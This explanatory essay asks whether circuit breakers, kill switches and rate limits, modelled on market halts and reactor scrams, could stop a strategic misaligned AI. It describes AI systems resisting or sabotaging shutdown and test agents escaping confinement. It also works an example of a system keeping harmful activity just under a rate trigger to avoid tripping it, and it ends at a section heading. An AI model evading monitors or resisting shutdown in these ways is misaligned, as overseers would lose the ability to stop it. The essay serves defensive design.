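# Would Pause Mechanisms Built for Simple Automation Stop a Strategic Superintelligent System?

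## What an automatic pause mechanism is and what it takes for granted

A pause mechanism stops or slows a running system when some condition holds, and many do so automatically. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far, nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading leaves its permitted range, and power grids disconnect when the frequency of the current drifts too far from its normal value. Engineers and regulators built these mechanisms for hazards that behave the same way whether or not an off-switch exists.

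Researchers and legislators now propose similar devices for artificial intelligence (AI). *Distributional AGI Safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a 2025 paper on the risks of many AI systems acting together, recommends automatic halts for networks of AI agents. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and payment accounts instead of only answering questions. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Whether such a device would work against a system that understood it depends first on what the device consists of.

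### Trigger, halt and restart rule

A pause mechanism has three parts. The trigger is a measured quantity and a threshold for it. The halt is whatever stops or slows when the quantity crosses the threshold. The restart rule determines when and under what conditions the system may run again.

The US stock market is a good example because all three parts are public and numerical. The measured quantity is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, compared with the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives three thresholds: falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and the restart rule depends only on that time having passed. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

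On Monday 9 March 2020, after a weekend of bad news about Covid-19 and a collapse in the oil price, the mechanism ran as designed. According to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021), the market opened at 9:30, the index crossed the 7% threshold at 9:34:13, and the exchanges began their reopening auctions at 9:49:13. Prices recovered a little, then slid again, and the index closed 7.6% down. Nobody had to find out why prices were falling before the halt began, or remove the cause before it ended. The halt met the modest aim described in the filing, which was to slow the effects of extreme declines.

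A pause mechanism can delay serious harm by halting the system or by making it go slower to avoid a halt. This delay is the time the mechanism buys, and it has value of its own.

A tighter threshold catches trouble before it does as much damage, but it also causes more false halts, set off by harmless activity. American exchanges soften this trade-off with a second, smaller mechanism for single shares. It draws a price band around the share's average over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait keeps a momentary blip from causing a pause. Other countries use different numbers. In South Korea, trading halted for 20 minutes on 23 June 2026, when the Kospi index fell 10% (Goldman and Towfighi, 2026, *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off*).

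### Circuit breakers, kill switches and rate limits

The market halt is a circuit breaker: it trips by itself at a preset threshold, and its operators expect to reset it soon afterwards. A kill switch is a halt that a person or authority orders, with the intention of stopping a system completely. A rate limit never stops anything. It caps how fast a system may act, for instance the number of orders a trader may send per second. (The phrase "circuit breakers" also names a method of training language models, which is a separate subject.)

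European trading law and the British version of its rules treat these tools as separate. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to have limits on orders per second, mechanisms to manage volatility, and a "kill functionality", and lists each separately. Firms that trade by algorithm need a kill function too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue they are connected to. This function does not reverse trades the algorithm has already made.

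The proposals for AI group the three tools under one name. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill, not yet law, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Throttling is a rate limit. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that the company, not an official, would carry out the government's order "as soon as practicable", and that milder steps, such as cutting the system's computing power or disabling one capability, could come before a full shutdown. The bill's triggers include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct.

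*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a mechanism closer to the stock exchange's. Its breakers would trip automatically on signs such as a jump in the number of transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. The response would start with higher transaction costs or rate limits on particular fast-moving agents and could end with a pause of all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This rule is much more demanding than the exchange's 15-minute wait because it requires a correct diagnosis.

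### Provable limits and heuristic ones

A market circuit breaker works without any theory of markets, and its 7% threshold does not come from a model of how crashes develop. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) treated this lack of a model as the defining weakness of all such mechanisms. He compared two kinds of limit for supervising machine-learning systems that act too fast for a human to approve each step.

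The stronger kind is a provable limit. His example is a set of rules for self-driving cars that lets the software drive in any way that keeps the car inside a safety envelope, a bounded region of positions and speeds. A car must stay far enough behind the next one to stop without hitting it, even if the car in front brakes as hard as is physically possible. One can prove that if every car follows the rules, none will collide. The proof requires full knowledge of the physics of braking, but no knowledge of what the driving software has learned.

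Manheim uses the market circuit breaker as an example of the weaker, heuristic kind of barrier, which is unrelated to how the system behind it behaves. This kind gives much less assurance. As evidence, Manheim cites known abuses that continue in markets with breakers, such as momentum ignition, in which a trading algorithm sets off a price movement to profit from it.

His own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, falls in between. Automated monitors, with some human help, watch for changes in the situation and adjust the limits at a speed people can manage. For example, a system that bans propaganda accounts could stop itself and wait for review if the accounts it is judging suddenly start behaving differently, because an opponent may be feeding it misleading examples. Manheim knew of no working system of this class and called the idea essentially a stop-gap. He also confined it to machine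 learning in narrow, well-defined domains and set aside very capable general systems as a separate danger. The contrast is still useful for those systems because, unlike a heuristic threshold, a provable limit holds against a clever adversary as long as the adversary cannot change the physics.

### Systems that can act against their own stop

Non-strategic automation is software or machinery whose behaviour does not depend on whether a pause mechanism exists. A strategic system can model the mechanism and choose its actions in light of it. (Human traders are strategic in this sense, and they know the thresholds. But a crash is the sum of thousands of their orders, and the sum has no plan.)

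In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has governed the stopping of machines, Perez (2026) draws the same line by distinguishing four kinds of stop.

The escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Even so, when an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button.

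Trained operators and automatic safety systems shut down a chemical plant in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

Stopping a train is difficult because it takes coordination, since stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile along the line and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver.

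Agentic AI combines these difficulties. Its activity runs across models, tools, cloud services and users, under several owners, none of whom can stop all of it. Unlike the other three, it can also act to resist being stopped. A train resists braking only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. Perez considers a counterexample, the Volkswagen diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests, and answers that managers and engineers devised that scheme, not the cars. The law has long dealt with people who evade a halt, but it has always been able to treat the machine itself as inert.

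Perez cites a July 2026 incident as proof that the problem now occurs outside the laboratory. OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents escaped confinement, which is not quite the same as resisting a halt, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

Superintelligence and alignment are easy to confuse with strategy. A superintelligent system would far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning. No such system exists yet, so every claim about one extrapolates from weaker systems. A system can be strategic long before it is superintelligent, because it only has to know about the mechanism and take it into account. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match what its developers and users intend, and it includes willingness to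 be stopped. A well-aligned strategic system could understand a circuit breaker perfectly and not interfere with it. The hard case is a system that is strategic, very capable and badly aligned.

### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on a similar distinction. The plan addresses extreme loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

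Accidental loss of control results from speed or from interactions between systems, without any system working against humans. For example, AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before a person can intervene, in a larger version of the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. In adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately works against human efforts to stop it.

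Gruetzemacher assigns circuit breakers to accidents because the dangerous behaviour then comes from the coupling between systems and stops when that coupling is broken. Operators can then investigate, repair and reset. He models circuit breakers for AI on market halts, the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors and the automatic disconnection of power grids, and thinks they could be introduced now with fairly little political difficulty.

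An adversary adapts, and a halt designed for quick reset lets it regain control. Against an adversary, he therefore proposes escalation modelled on nuclear strategy. Officials would first isolate particular systems, then cut networks and, at the extreme, shut down power, with each step authorised at a higher level than the last. They would keep every step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

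This framework is conceptual and untested. Its reasoning about adversaries seems sound insofar as a timed reset is plainly unsuited to an opponent who can wait. The way it sorts emergencies is less convincing, because Gruetzemacher's accidental category also includes slow dependence on AI over many years, and a device that trips and resets within minutes can do little about that. He also describes a case in which many entrenched AI systems together produce what looks like hostile action but results only from complexity. An operator would have to tell that case from a real adversary before choosing a response, but the framework does not cover detection or verification. His one exception to his rule is that breakers with extreme thresholds might work in both kinds of emergency if people could no longer carry out containment themselves.

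### Five assumptions

Circuit breakers work on stock exchanges because a falling market meets several unwritten assumptions: harm shows in time, one halt is enough, the pause leaves things safer, and nothing adapts to the trigger or attacks the halt. Ordinary accidents can violate the first three assumptions, but only something with a purpose can violate the last.

1. The hazard does not adapt to the trigger. An index has no reason to stop at a fall of 6.9%. Nor does it wait for 3:25 p.m., after which a fall of 7% or 13% no longer halts anything. A strategic system that knew the numbers could do either.

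2. Harm shows in time to stop it. Response time runs from the first harmful act to an effective halt, and it adds together detection, decision and execution. Share prices are about as fast and clear a signal as anyone could want, yet on 16 March 2020 the index crossed its threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had finished their opening auctions. Signals that people must interpret are worse. Perez recounts the 2014 gas release at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, where operators received several alarms and put them down to a familiar fault. Four workers died.

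3. The hazard does not act on the halt. A falling index cannot reach into the exchange's computers. Human attackers can do the equivalent: in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that its makers had built to reprogram the safety controllers themselves, and it came to light only because it shut the plant down by accident. The AI Kill Switch Act runs straight into this assumption, because one of its triggers is an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The emergency order would then go to a company whose last attempt at a shutdown had met with sabotage.

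4. Cutting one known point is enough. American exchanges halt together, and the options exchanges halt with them, so a seller has nowhere obvious to go. Perez warns that stopping an AI agent at one site may leave its activity running at another. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes the practical version of the objection in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*: AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it" first.

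5. Conditions are safer after the pause than before it. On 9 March 2020 the index ended the day lower than the level at which trading had stopped, and no great harm followed. A halted system can also be more dangerous than a running one. In July 2013 a train of crude oil stood parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed, and that left nothing to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. With an adversarial AI system the danger lies in the restart, since, as Gruetzemacher points out, lifting containment before neutralising the threat restores the situation that made containment necessary.

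## The record of automatic halts against automation that does not plan

American stock and futures exchanges have a long public record of automatic halts. They wrote most of their current rules after a day when the old ones failed. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes this history. Exchange representatives and advisers from trading firms compiled it at the regulator's request. The exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day the previous October.

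The exchanges set those first triggers at falls of 250 and 400 index points, which then meant 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. By 27 October 1997, when the mechanism tripped for the first time, the lower trigger had been raised to 350 points, but that was a drop of only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices fell again, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found little evidence that buyers had been running out, which made this close to a false halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

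### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Those thresholds were in force when American markets fell and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in the final findings listed under the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Prices were already weak that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

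High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold heavily to get rid of them, and the price dropped about 3%. Few other buyers were left, so these firms increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades all counted as volume, and higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

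At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, called stop logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it went on selling the rest until about 2:51, while the price rose.

The five-second pause gave buying orders time to return and some of the selling pressure time to ease, though it was too short for anyone to reconsider what American companies were worth. It probably also interrupted the loop in which rapid resale raised the volume and higher volume sped up the selling. The selling program did not adapt to the pause. It kept selling at its fixed share of volume, which the returning buyers could absorb. An opponent could have held its orders during the pause and released them all just after reopening, when there were few orders to trade against, or moved to another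 market in the meantime.

CME Group (2010) objected to the attention paid to this seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while they were being sold. Those figures do not settle much, because the problem was that the seller tied its pace to volume when volume was no longer a sign of real buyers. The regulators' advisory committee, as reported in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That seems right, because a pause of seconds can bring stranded orders back but cannot help much if investors have good reason to sell.

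Individual shares fared worse than the futures. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which switched off their systems when prices moved too far. Each pause made sense for its own firm, but together they removed the buyers, and the only orders left in some shares were placeholders at prices nobody had expected to trade at. Some shares sold for one cent. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

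The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the Dow fell about 9% and the threshold was 10%. A 10% fall would not have stopped trading either, since under the 1998 rules that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

### New rules and the test of 24 August 2015

The SEC first approved halts for single shares, in June 2010. Trading in a share stopped for five minutes across all US markets if its price had moved 10% within the preceding five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Such a halt comes after the bad trades have begun. On 31 May 2012, the SEC approved price bands to replace these halts, and the bands are meant to prevent those trades (SEC investor bulletin, *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*).

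The exchanges changed the market-wide rules at the same time. They replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, recalculated the thresholds daily instead of quarterly, and lowered the first trigger from 10% to 7%. They also adopted the current 15-minute halts and a later afternoon cut-off, under which halts would have been available at the time of the Flash Crash.

The opening of trading on Monday 24 August 2015 strained both mechanisms, and the market-wide breaker did not trip. SEC staff explained why in the research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints their summary. The S&P 500 index uses each share's price on its home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the rest, the index was still using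 Friday's closing prices. It showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest fund holding the same shares fell 7.8%.

With live prices the index would probably have crossed 7%, so the breaker had a sensible threshold and a working halt but did not trigger because its measurement was out of date. The missed halt may have done little harm, since the fund was trading above its opening price by 9:40 without any market-wide halt.

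The price bands had the opposite trouble. They produced 1,278 pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. About 80% of such products had no pause at all. The ones that did tended to pause repeatedly. In a sample of 462 funds that the consultancy Cornerstone Research analysed for the SEC, 90 paused at least once, 50 paused more than four times and one paused 11 times. (The covering memo in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) gives 90 as the number with no pause, but Cornerstone's own breakdown shows that it is the number that had one.)

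If a fund trips 11 times, the first ten pauses did not calm its trading. Cornerstone also compared three funds that all track the S&P 500. Two kept fairly close to the futures price. The third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times the average. The disruption may have caused the pauses rather than the reverse, and Cornerstone called its work exploratory. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of the orders that normally absorb it. If so, the pauses were partly a symptom of the disruption. The day does show that halting one fund at a time is a weak remedy when the disturbance affects the whole market and many of the shares inside the fund have not started trading.

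The exchanges later tightened the restart rule. A pause in a single share now lasts until the share's home exchange has reopened trading by its normal procedure (Federal Register, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment*, 2017).

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold first tripped on 9 March 2020, then three more times over the next nine days. The Working Group's figures show how the index moved from the previous close on each of those days.

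| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Mechanically, the halt worked very well. A computer checked the index every second, and when the index crossed the threshold, trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. After each halt ended, every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes. The exchanges had also practised, because the operators of the shared data feeds test the system four times a year.

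The only manual step was at the CME, which did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce the halt, then stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays. On all four days, staff had opened the call before the threshold was reached because they could see the fall coming.

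It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, without causing harm, and noted that prices were less volatile after trading reopened. This is weak evidence, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell. The first quarter of an hour is normally the most volatile part of the day, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The group was also assessing its own members' mechanism.

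Research using detailed trading data has found mixed effects. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. It found that the halts increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening. The halts also raised trading volume and attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that they were stabilising on balance. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts.

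These results can be reconciled if trading is rough in the first minutes after a restart and then improves. None of them suggests that a halt stops prices from falling. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, and the 15-minute halts did not reverse the wider decline. They were still of some use because they gave people time to find buyers and check their positions.

Exchanges elsewhere still rely on the same design, as South Korea's did in June 2026. (Human traders who see a halt coming may also sell sooner to beat it, a complaint made about China's short-lived breaker of 2016.)

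### Knight Capital, where nothing stopped the software

All these halts are triggered by prices. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault that such halts were poorly suited to catching. The SEC's 2013 order penalising the firm describes what happened.

Knight had installed new software for routing customers' orders on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, orders reaching that server set off old code that should have been removed years before. The old code did not track whether customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges. While processing 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

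Knight's system generated 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading started, engineers had to diagnose the fault while the system was running. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because the old code then ran on those servers too.

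Knight's software was not hiding anything or resisting anyone, but the firm had no automatic control that compared its total position with its capital and blocked further orders when the position grew too large. Such a limit would have required no understanding of the bug. Market-wide breakers could not replace it, because a firm can ruin itself without moving the S&P 500 by 7%. A halt has to measure the harm it is supposed to stop and be placed at a point that the harmful actions pass through.

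### Why a reactor can stop at once and a chemical plant often cannot

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, is among the most reliable automatic halts. The reactor's power comes from a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons, and control rods absorb neutrons. In a common design, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. A safety signal cuts the current, the rods fall under gravity, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. The rods also fall if the magnets lose power. Neutrons cannot learn to avoid the rods, so a scram that works today will work for the same reason next year.

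A halt works only if it pushes the system in the right direction. At Chernobyl in 1986, pressing the emergency button contributed to the surge that destroyed the reactor, because graphite sections of the control rods briefly increased the reaction in part of the core as the rods went in. The halt failed because the engineers had got the physics wrong, not because the reactor adapted to it.

A scram also stops only the chain reaction. The radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first around 6 or 7% of full power, and pumps must carry that heat away for days. At Fukushima in March 2011, all three running reactors scrammed correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

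Leftover energy is also why many chemical plants need the ordered shutdown that Perez describes. Some reactions produce heat and speed up as they get hotter. Operators therefore first stop feeding in raw materials, then keep stirring and cooling while the remaining material reacts or cools down, release pressure, and only then switch off the pumps.

An accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, shows that stopping a process partway through can be dangerous. On the morning of 10 July 1976, workers interrupted a batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and went home. The usual explanation is that heat left in the upper wall of the vessel warmed the surface of the unstirred mixture until a runaway reaction began. About seven hours after the halt, the vessel released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over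 the surrounding towns.

### What the successful halts had in common

The five-second pause in Chicago, the halts of March 2020 and an ordinary reactor scram all acted on a current measurement closely tied to the danger. The 2015 breaker had the same threshold as the 2020 breaker but failed because it lacked current prices. Each of the three successful halts also covered all or nearly all of the process causing the trouble. Pausing scattered funds in 2015 did much less, and when trading firms paused on their own in 2010, other people's orders kept running without buyers.

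Conditions also improved during the halt, as buyers returned to the futures market and pumps carried heat out of the reactor. A pause during which nothing improves only postpones the problem, and at Fukushima and Seveso the danger grew after the halt.

Finally, the processes being halted had no plan for getting around the halt. The selling program of 2010 kept following its instructions after the pause, and neutrons don't adapt to a shutdown system. This also allowed people to improve the halts by trial and error. Exchanges set their first trigger at 12%, let it shrink to under 5%, raised it to 10% and then lowered it to 7%. After each bad day they could adjust the rule without worrying that the next crash would be planned around it. Markets survived every one of those mistakes, so exchanges could always revise the rule again.

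## Test the trigger against a system that knows it

Traders know the thresholds that trigger a market circuit breaker. Some rush to trade before a halt, which helps cause it, while others hold back to prevent it. Markets have the longest record of both responses, and an AI system that knew what would trigger its own pause could respond in either way.

### The magnet effect

Suppose a share index is down 4% and trading will halt if it falls 5%. A fund that needs cash today may not be able to sell in an hour, so it sells now, at a worse price than it would have got by spreading its sales over the afternoon. Other funds do the same, and their combined selling pushes the index towards 5%, so the halt happens partly because they expected it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

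Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, derived the effect from a theoretical model in which compulsory halts lead traders to trade earlier than would otherwise suit them. This can make prices more variable and exaggerate the movements the halt is meant to restrain.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that this can happen without panic or secret information. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a stock will pay out at the end of the day. The optimists borrow money to buy more of it. A breaker closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls by a set percentage.

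An optimist who still had a loan when trading halted could not sell if the news got worse, and might be unable to repay. So no optimist will hold stock on borrowed money at the threshold. The price has to fall to what the pessimists think the stock is worth, even if they own only a small share of the wealth. Optimists can foresee this, so they sell and repay their loans as the price approaches the threshold. Their sales lower the price and widen its swings, and the wider swings make a halt more likely.

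The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds an analysis of market data that supports the model's predictions.

According to the 2017 version, a designer who sets a breaker's threshold from records that predate it can badly underestimate how often the breaker will trip and make the threshold too tight. Those records show how people traded when they had no halt to anticipate. The first circuit breakers for AI agents would have the same problem, because their designers would have to start from logs of agents that ran without one.

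### China's breaker of January 2016

China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a year of extreme price movements. The breaker tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell through both thresholds. After the first halt, trading resumed for only seven minutes before the market closed. On Thursday the index fell through both thresholds again, this time faster. According to two notices from Hong Kong's exchange operator, HKEX, both titled *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), the first halt lasted from 9:42 to 9:57 and the market closed at 9:58, after about 13 minutes of trading in total.

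The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator blamed a "magnet effect" that drew investors to sell as the index neared its limits.

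Analysts quoted by Fortune thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together, which seems to explain much of what happened. American exchanges leave six percentage points between their first and second thresholds, while China left two. Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed knew that a further fall of about 2% would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell in the first minute.

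Still, the speed of the second fall does not prove that the breaker caused it. Shanghai share prices fell 12% between 31 December and 7 January, and with that much selling, the market might have dropped another 2% quickly under any rules.

Studies of the two days disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists a 2016 paper by Hao that found no magnet effect in the Chinese market as a whole. It also describes later work by Wang, Xu and Zhang, who used records of individual orders. They found that the breaker did not reduce selling pressure and seemed to produce a magnet effect in individual shares.

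*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, on one measure, the pull grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. This is only indirect evidence about people rushing to sell, because the paper measured the pull in a small group of shares that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

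### The evidence against a magnet effect

Of the 33 empirical studies that Sifat and Mohamad tabulate across all countries, 21 find a magnet effect and 12 do not. The effect appears more often in shares than in futures. A study of US Treasury bond futures found a mild repellent effect, with prices tending to turn back from the limit.

Among the twelve is Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, who examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two large European trading venues. The WFE study of the American halts of March 2020 also found no rush. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before trading stopped. (The WFE represents exchanges, which have an interest in that answer.)

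All these studies are hard to interpret because nobody can observe the same day with and without a breaker. A market that is falling fast often keeps falling, so an index that speeds towards its threshold may be responding only to bad news. Researchers therefore look for more specific signs that traders anticipate a halt. In one American study in the survey, traders cancelled unusually many buying orders during the nine minutes before the Dow approached its trigger in 1997. Those cancellations look like anticipation, but frightened buyers also cancel orders when no halt is near.

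The magnet effect is probably real in some markets and small or absent in others. It should be strongest where a halt would trap people for a long time, as the second Chinese threshold did. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a theoretical model in which the effect is weaker when volatility, rather than the size of the price fall, triggers the halt.

An AI system's equivalent of selling early would be to carry out a harmful act sooner because a halt was coming. This makes sense only if the system can finish before the halt takes effect. Otherwise, it does better to avoid the halt.

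### Traders who stay below the threshold

Some traders already behave this way. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) models traders with private information about a share's value. They profit while trading continues, so they trade less to reduce the chance of a halt. In the model, this raises trading costs for small investors, whom the halt was supposed to protect.

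Real markets provide some evidence of such restraint. Sifat and Mohamad describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak of the 2,000 largest American stocks before and after trading barriers were introduced in 2010. Its results are consistent with well-informed traders avoiding prices near the barrier so as not to trip it, as is the cautious trading that the WFE found in March 2020.

A trader who fears being unable to sell hurries, while one who gains from continued trading holds back. An AI system with a long harmful project would usually hold back too, because it would lose more from a halt and any investigation that followed than from working slowly. The breaker would then never trip, and the breaker's log would look the same as it would for a harmless system. The threshold would still slow the project, because the system would have to stay under it.

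### How a rate trigger becomes a speed limit

An invented example shows how large that effect could be. An AI system does harmless work that averages 60 units an hour, where a unit might be a file opened or a message sent. The hourly totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 50 and 70. A circuit breaker trips if the total for an hour reaches 100. Serious harm requires 10,000 harmful units, which the breaker counts the same as harmless ones.

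Without the breaker, the system could act at 10,000 units an hour and finish in one hour. To avoid tripping it, the system has to stay under 100 units an hour while keeping up its ordinary work, because people would notice if that stopped. This leaves about 40 units an hour to spare on average, so finishing would take 250 hours, or a little over ten days.

Lowering the trigger from 100 to 80 halves the spare room to 20 units an hour and doubles the time to 500 hours. But harmless work then trips the breaker about once every 44 hours, instead of about once every 31,600 hours (3.6 years), because 80 is only two standard deviations above the average total, while 100 is four.

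| Trigger (units an hour) | Spare room for harmful units | Hours needed for serious harm | Average time between false halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50 | 200 | about 400 years |
| 100 | 40 | 250 | 3.6 years |
| 90 | 30 | 333 | 31 days |
| 80 | 20 | 500 | 44 hours |
| 70 | 10 | 1,000 | 6 hours |

Lowering the trigger increases false halts much faster than it increases the delay. Going from 100 to 80 doubles the delay but makes false halts about 700 times as common. Very busy hours also occur more often in real activity than a bell curve predicts, so the figures of 3.6 and 400 years are optimistic.

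False halts do harm beyond lost work. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. Staff who restart a system every second day after finding nothing wrong are also likely to stop checking carefully.

Engineers who defend industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and waterworks, face the same choice and have a good way to measure it. They compare the worst damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm with how often false alarms occur. The second and fourth columns of the table show both figures for the example.

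Testing a trigger against a system that knows it is better than the more common practice of measuring what share of attacks it catches. A trigger set at 100 units an hour would catch every attempt to work at 10,000 units an hour, but it would still allow 40 harmful units an hour indefinitely.

The speed limit has one major advantage against a strategic system. If the system can't cause harm without using the counted quantity, limiting that quantity comes close to what Manheim calls a provable limit, because a system with 40 spare units can't get 400 by planning.

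The weak point is the designers' estimate that serious harm requires 10,000 units of activity. A more capable system might achieve the same harm with 1,000 units, and the breaker would then delay it by 25 hours. Many copies, each staying under its own threshold, would shorten the delay further. Nobody could estimate with confidence how much activity a superintelligent system would need.

### When the speed limit fails

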